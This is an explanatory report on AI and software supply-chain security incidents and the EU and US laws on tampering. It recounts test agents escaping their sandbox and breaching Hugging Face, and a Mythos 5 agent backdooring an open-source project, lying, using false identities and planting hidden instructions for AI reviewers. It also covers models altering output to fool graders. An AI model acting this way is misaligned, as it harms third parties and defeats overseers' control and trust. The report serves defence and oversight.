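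Aqua's experience shows the danger of replacing credentials gradually. If an old administrator token still works while staff create new keys, the attacker can use it to copy the new keys. The enterprise should cut off the old access first, even if this interrupts some services for a few hours. The October attacker began testing stolen keys after about four and a half hours, so waiting until the next working day could give an attacker time to use them.

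Staff then need to examine what happened between the theft and the revocation. In some of the environments Wiz studied, the attacker listed users and permissions after testing the keys. Investigators would look for new accounts, unfamiliar access tokens, unusual charges for AI models and changes to source code. An enterprise that publishes software should also compare its recent releases with their sources, because the attackers may have used its credentials to infect its customers.

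This work can take much longer than removing the package. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was a victim of the TanStack attack on 11 May. Mandiant began investigating the company's logs on 1 June and eventually found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

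## 2026: AI agents as attackers and defenders of software

The attacker behind LiteLLM's October release had copied an owner's token from a platform for running AI coding agents. Three months earlier, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could attack computers. Criminals were already using AI to write malicious code and phishing emails, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an AI system had carried out the entire intrusion at Hugging Face.

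### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and the agents working on those 198 were the most likely to look for another way to get the answer.

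The agents were not supposed to have internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages so that machines don't have to contact the public registries. But the agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet through it. They also used it to leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Willison, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

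OpenAI had received warnings. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity made it stop working, and resumed testing on a rebuilt server on 7 July. The agents regained access to the internet the next day.

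They then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' access tokens, all with write access to the platform, in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its credentials when it processed the file. Another dataset made a server run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers.

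### What the agents could change

The table compares the places the agents wrote to with what reached other users. The first four rows concern Hugging Face, and the last concerns OpenAI's own network.

| Target | What the agents did | What reached other users |
|---|---|---|
| Public models and datasets | Obtained 14 users' write tokens, uploaded malicious datasets and used public datasets to carry commands and stolen data | No evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that people use |
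| Production servers | Ran commands on 41 of them | No evidence of altered content |
| Private source code | Changed one repository and started an automated build that ran their code | Nothing, since nobody merged or released the change |
| Container images and published packages | No known change | Nothing, according to Hugging Face |
| Image store at OpenAI | Put their own container image under a trusted name | No evidence that any other workload ran it |

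The statement about public content comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure also describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean", but does not explain how the company verified them. The investigation of the agents' actions is better documented. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators retrieved logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with Hugging Face's own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

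The reconstruction covers only the actions that investigators could recover. A change made with a user's genuine token is also harder to recognise, because the platform records it as that user's work. A company that had kept the hashes of its chosen models from before July could find out whether those models had changed by downloading them again and comparing the hashes.

The agents came close to the software Hugging Face releases. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, they obtained a GitHub token that could write code and propose changes. They used such access to run a program inside an automated build, the kind of place where the TanStack attacker found a publishing token.

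The agents probably left Hugging Face's public models unaltered because changing them would not have helped find the answers to a test. In OpenAI's network, where altering a file would help, they exploited a flaw in Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so that a machine they had to attack would run it. OpenAI's systems would have rejected the substitute if they had requested the image by its hash instead of its name.

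### The Mythos 5 package

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found three incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in each case a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The environments should have been sealed but were misconfigured.

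In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells for security work, published a malicious Python package on PyPI. Automated scanners got it removed after an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems (Willison, 2026). One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent credentials from that company's system to the model.

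The one-hour response was faster than PyPI's response to the malicious LiteLLM releases in March and October. But this package had no established users, so the small number of victims is weak evidence of how much harm the same delay would cause with a popular library. The security company's experience also shows that a scanner that runs packages needs the same isolation as a machine that tests model files.

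Anthropic found the incidents only when it went back through its records. PyPI's scanners had dealt with the package without anyone needing to know that an AI model had written it. A company that blocks packages less than a few days old would not have installed it.

### Pressure on an open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. In July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two exercises that simulate a company's network. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those attempts. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the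 17 came from a single agent, so the totals do not show how likely each model is to misbehave.

That agent had searched the internet for anything related to its exercise and found a developer whose email domain also appeared in the test machine's records. The developer had nothing to do with the test, but the agent set out to put a backdoor in the developer's software because it wrongly assumed that an automatic update would then install the backdoor inside the simulated network.

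The agent proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden code to install malware. This code was designed not to run in automated tests, so a reviewer who relied on them would have seen nothing wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer.

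Over 34 hours, the agent denied this, rewrote the history of its proposal to remove the evidence, and replaced the hidden code twice. It used a second account to claim that an ordinary user had reviewed the change and found no problem. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer under false identities, sometimes with malicious downloads. Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal.

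Human attackers have used similar pressure. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The person who added it had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to accept help. An agent can keep up this pressure on many projects at once without getting tired, and volunteers who maintain software alone don't have as much time to respond.

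Willison quotes AISI as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The target had to reject the change whether or not the model recognised this.

### AI as a reviewer

Defenders also used AI in these incidents. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the company says that linking several of these alerts exposed the intrusion. It then used AI to analyse the agents' log in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. It has not published how many false alarms the alert system raises or how many attacks it misses. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company's improvements after the attack included making sure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

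Hugging Face first sent the log to commercial models for analysis, but their safety filters rejected it because it was full of real attack commands. Investigators had to use GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on the company's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

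OpenAI has tested a reviewer that checks an agent's actions instead of its code. When an agent requests an action that needs extra permission, a second model examines the request and either blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the agents' tendency to break into systems to less than 1% of its original level.

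Both results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the incident. The first comes from testing the reviewer on an attack that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also does not report how often the reviewer would flag harmless actions. The 1% is relative to the rate for unprotected agents, so the number of remaining break-ins depends on that rate. If unprotected agents broke into something in 20% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 break-ins in 10,000 runs.

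Qin and colleagues, by contrast, reported figures for both missed attacks and false alarms for DITTO, their AI-assisted scanner for model files. A company considering an AI reviewer for packages or code changes should ask for the same two figures, preferably from a test the vendor did not design. It could also run the reviewer on its own past changes for a month before letting it block anything.

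OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But faster detection would not have been enough, because staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue. The more useful change is probably OpenAI's new rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

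### Attempts to mislead AI reviewers

AI reviewers can also be targets. The Mythos 5 agent posted a bug report that contained instructions for AI coding assistants and named three of these assistants. It put the instructions in a comment that GitHub hides on the web page but includes in the data that software reads. An AI reviewer would therefore have seen instructions that a human reviewer reading the web page would not.

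OpenAI's models sometimes tried to deceive automated graders by erasing or altering their own output to hide cheating, or by printing text meant to mislead the grader. OpenAI says the models tried to change their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Those logs were useful because the models could not edit them. Whoever proposes a change can rewrite its history, as the Mythos 5 agent did, so a reviewer needs a separate copy of every version.

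A project can also remove hidden comments before an AI reviewer reads a proposal, or show them to the human. Neither measure stops instructions placed in visible text. The safest arrangement lets the AI reviewer comment on a change but not merge it, publish it or read any secrets, so that a deceived reviewer can do little harm.

### Permissions for agents

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques in the Hugging Face attack were not new, only the speed and independence of the attacker. It recommends familiar defences, including minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. For a company whose programmers use coding agents, these could mean the following defaults:

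| Action | Default for the agent |
|---|---|
| Read the source code needed for a task | Allowed until the task ends |
| Write code | Allowed only on a separate branch |
| Install packages | Allowed only from an internal store that the agent cannot write to |
| Merge code into the main version | A person decides |
| Change build workflows or approval rules | Not allowed |
| Publish a package, model or container image | Not allowed |

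Each agent should have its own credential. OpenAI's agents shared one for Artifactory, which let them all use the same message board. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell which agent did what. A credential that expires after an hour limits what a thief can do later, but an agent can still misuse it during that hour, so the credential's scope matters more than its lifetime.

Agents rarely need publishing rights, because an agent can prepare a release and a separate pipeline can publish it once a person approves. That person should not rely on passing tests, which would not have revealed the hidden code in the Mythos 5 agent's proposal. The approval must come from an account that no agent can use. GitHub has introduced safer defaults for workflows that run on outsiders' proposals, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

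These limits slow work down, so a company may want to relax them for low-risk tasks. An agent that updates an internal help page could reasonably publish without approval if staff can undo the change, but an agent that maintains a software library with thousands of users should still need approval.

Narrow permissions limit only the credentials that a company gives its agents. OpenAI's agents got much of their access from tokens that other people had left in public, so the company running the agents also has to restrict which outside systems they can reach. The internal package store needs particular care because it is often the only route left open. Organisations that agents could attack should search public sites for their own tokens and revoke any they find.

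## Legal duties, 2024 to 2028: who must protect AI systems against alteration

Until recently, companies could mostly decide for themselves whether to sign their models, keep build records or limit what an AI agent could publish. Laws in the European Union and two US states now make some protection against alteration compulsory. They take effect in stages:

| Date | Duty that begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act: security of the largest general-purpose models |
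| 1 January 2026 | California: published security plans from the largest AI developers |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: reports of attacks on products |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: rules similar to California's |
| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation: protection of safety software and data |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems with listed uses, such as recruitment |
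| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, with matching rules for machinery |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its security duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

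Article 15(5) covers alteration. Its text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, has three parts:

1. The system must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
2. The provider's security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.
3. Where appropriate, the measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control certain attacks. These include data poisoning and the manipulation of ready-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

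The full wording, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a recital (an explanatory note accompanying an EU law) also mentions the underlying computer infrastructure. A provider should therefore protect its build servers as well as its model.

The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other tool. A provider that trains on its own hospital scans could reasonably choose different measures from one that uses a web crawl. It is unclear how a regulator would treat a provider that took every recognised precaution and still trained on 250 poisoned web pages. The phrase "third parties" arguably excludes an employee who changes a prompt without permission, as happened at xAI. The third part has no such limit and would cover an employee who poisoned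 the training data.

A provider often can't check how somebody else trained a base model. The Act therefore requires the supplier of a model or component to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

These duties were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also confirmed that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply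 by 2 August 2030 in any case. Breaches of Article 15 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*.

Providers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The related recital focuses on leaks, theft and unauthorised access more than on alteration, although an intruder who can steal weights can often change them too.

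Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Under the Omnibus, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its section on "protection against corruption" covers both accidental damage and deliberate tampering. According to the text published by EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, manufacturers must design a machine to meet these requirements:

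- **Identification.** The manufacturer identifies the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protects them adequately against corruption.
- **Inventory.** The machine can show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely.
- **Evidence.** The machine collects evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
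- **Connections.** Connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. Hardware that carries signals or data relevant to accessing the critical software needs protection against corruption too.

Another section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The machine must also log interventions and each uploaded version of its safety software, and keep the log for five years after the upload. If its behaviour can evolve and it operates with some autonomy, it must record data about its safety decisions and keep it for a year. Manufacturers have to show these records to a national authority only if the authority makes a reasoned request.

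This resembles the Tripwire procedure, which also uses an inventory and a record of changes, but the regulation does not specify where the manufacturer should keep the evidence. Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controller, and similar malware could falsify a log stored on the same device. A careful manufacturer would sign the log entries and regularly copy them to another system.

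Without the Omnibus, a high-risk vision system in a machine would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where Article 15 does not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

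Until the new requirements apply, machinery manufacturers must protect critical data but have no explicit duty to deal with poisoned training data. A regulator could argue that training data is critical data, but it usually stays with the manufacturer rather than entering the machine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers far more products. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes its scope as hardware and software available on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. The CRA also covers online processing that a product needs to work, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website.

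Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker has reliably been shown to have used. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. This includes an incident that has put malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

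| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the early warning only has to indicate a reportable event and name the member states where the product is available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

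The duty covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that knew before 11 September 2026 that a flaw was being exploited does not have to report it, but one that now discovers that an old flaw is being exploited must. The malicious LiteLLM release in October would probably have been reportable if the company supplies that software commercially in the EU. The warning would have been due shortly before 13:00 UTC on 22 October, 24 hours after the company learned of the release.

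From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also build products that report corruption and protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised. They must assess cybersecurity risks, check components from other suppliers, keep a software bill of materials and distribute security updates safely. Products first sold before that date are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

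For open-source software, the duties depend on who supplies it and why:

- A volunteer who publishes a package without any commercial activity has no duties under the CRA.
- A foundation or company that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without selling it, may be a "steward". Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined. Their reporting duties start on 11 December 2027.
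- A company that supplies open-source software as part of its business is a manufacturer, with the full duties.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, which overlooks the later date for stewards.

A company that puts a volunteer's package into its own product is responsible for the result. This is sensible because the company earns money from the product and can afford to examine the package. But the duty may not help a maintainer like the one the Mythos 5 agent pressured, unless companies also contribute money or reviewers.

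### A new vision model for a robot arm

Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a robot arm in September 2028. A vision model analyses a camera feed and stops the arm when a person comes too close. Two months later, the manufacturer finds that the model often misses people in reflective jackets. It retrains the model and sends the new weights to customers over the internet.

| Law | Records | Checks | Reports |
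|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The new software version and evidence of the update, for five years; data on safety decisions, for one year if the model's behaviour can evolve; revised technical documents | A new look at the hazards; review by an independent body if the change could affect an approval it gave | None for a routine update; logs if an authority makes a reasoned request |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An updated risk assessment and bill of materials | Security of the new model and any outside components; safe delivery of the update | None for a routine update; the three reports above after a severe incident or exploited flaw |
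| AI Act, through additions to the Machinery Regulation | Probably automatic logs and documents on training and testing | Probably resistance to data and model poisoning, and continued monitoring after sale | Probably reports of serious incidents |

The last row is marked "probably" because it depends on how the Commission words the new requirements, which must reflect the AI Act articles named in the Omnibus.

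The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a model with fixed weights does, even if the manufacturer replaces the weights every few months. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with an assessment body before the first sale.

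Suppose that at 9 am on a Monday the manufacturer discovers that an intruder altered the weights in its release pipeline and that customers have installed the altered version. The early warning is due by 9 am on Tuesday, the fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday, and the final report within a month of that notification. The manufacturer also has to tell affected customers, who should stop using the arms until they have clean weights. The five-year log should show which arms received the altered version and when.

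If the intruder had instead poisoned the training images, the log would show nothing unusual, but it would still help the manufacturer find the affected arms once somebody noticed the problem.

Fewer duties would apply if the update were made in March 2027. The manufacturer would have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements for a newly sold arm and report attacks under the CRA, but the CRA's other duties and the new AI requirements would not yet apply. The duties would also be lighter if the camera only helped the arm find screws on a conveyor belt. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for automation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

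### Cost, overlap and missing standards

Companies complained that the AI Act was expensive to comply with, and the EU largely accepted this. The Omnibus says that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". It postpones the high-risk duties and gives smaller companies a simpler form for their technical documents and lower maximum fines. Because of the delay, a job applicant assessed by a high-risk system, for example, will wait 16 months longer for the protection of Article 15. The exemption for existing designs may also discourage improvements, because a significant change to an old system triggers the full set of duties.

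The overlap between the laws is also a fair complaint. The same robot arm could fall under the Machinery Regulation, the CRA and parts of the AI Act, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that many manufacturers also have duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations. One break-in could therefore require several reports. The EU has responded by letting the same compliance work count under two laws where it can. A high-risk system that meets the CRA's requirements is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity covers them. That condition matters because ordinary product security measures might do nothing about poisoned training data.

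ENISA's single reporting platform also partly helps, because a manufacturer files one report there instead of notifying each country. However, the platform opened only on the day the duty began, and companies' software could not submit reports to it automatically, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was* (2026). It also handles only CRA reports. Storing details of unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. A national authority can delay passing a report to other countries on justified security grounds, according to the European Commission's *CRA reporting*.

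The lack of standards is the most serious of the three problems. A harmonised standard turns a phrase like "adequately protected" into specific steps, and a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply. Without one, each manufacturer must decide what is adequate and may find out years later that a regulator disagrees. For some products the AI Act covers directly, a manufacturer can assess its own work only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent official specifications. Without these, it must pay for an outside assessment.

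EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet, but that the safety requirements still apply in full. The EU says manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. This helps only once those standards exist, and their delay was one of the reasons for the Omnibus. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with other product laws by August 2027, but a manufacturer designing an arm for sale in early 2027 has to make its decisions before then.

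### Voluntary documents and US state laws

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI models and systems, around the end of 2025. It grew out of a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release, record where public training data came from, and log changes to system prompts. These measures are much more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act. The standard is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, but it is still a good starting point for a company that has to show a regulator what it did.

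NIST has been writing two documents that will be voluntary for private companies even once final. Its Cyber AI Profile, which appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The second is a set of "control overlays", which select and adapt controls from NIST's existing security catalogue for particular uses, such as running AI agents or developing models. NIST proposed the overlays in August 2025 and planned to release them in stages. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so they could require their suppliers to follow an overlay by putting it in a contract. The joint AI data security guidance of 2025 is also voluntary.

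California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, is binding. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act is more specific about this threat than the EU's duty for general-purpose models, but developers choose their own controls, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. Customers and journalists can, however, compare the published frameworks of competing developers.

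California's reporting duty is much narrower than the CRA's. A developer must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and normally has 15 days from discovering the incident to do so. If an intruder planted a backdoor in a model used by millions of people, the developer would not have to report it under this provision until someone was hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

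The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The future of both laws is somewhat uncertain because a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order alone cannot repeal a state law, so developers must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.
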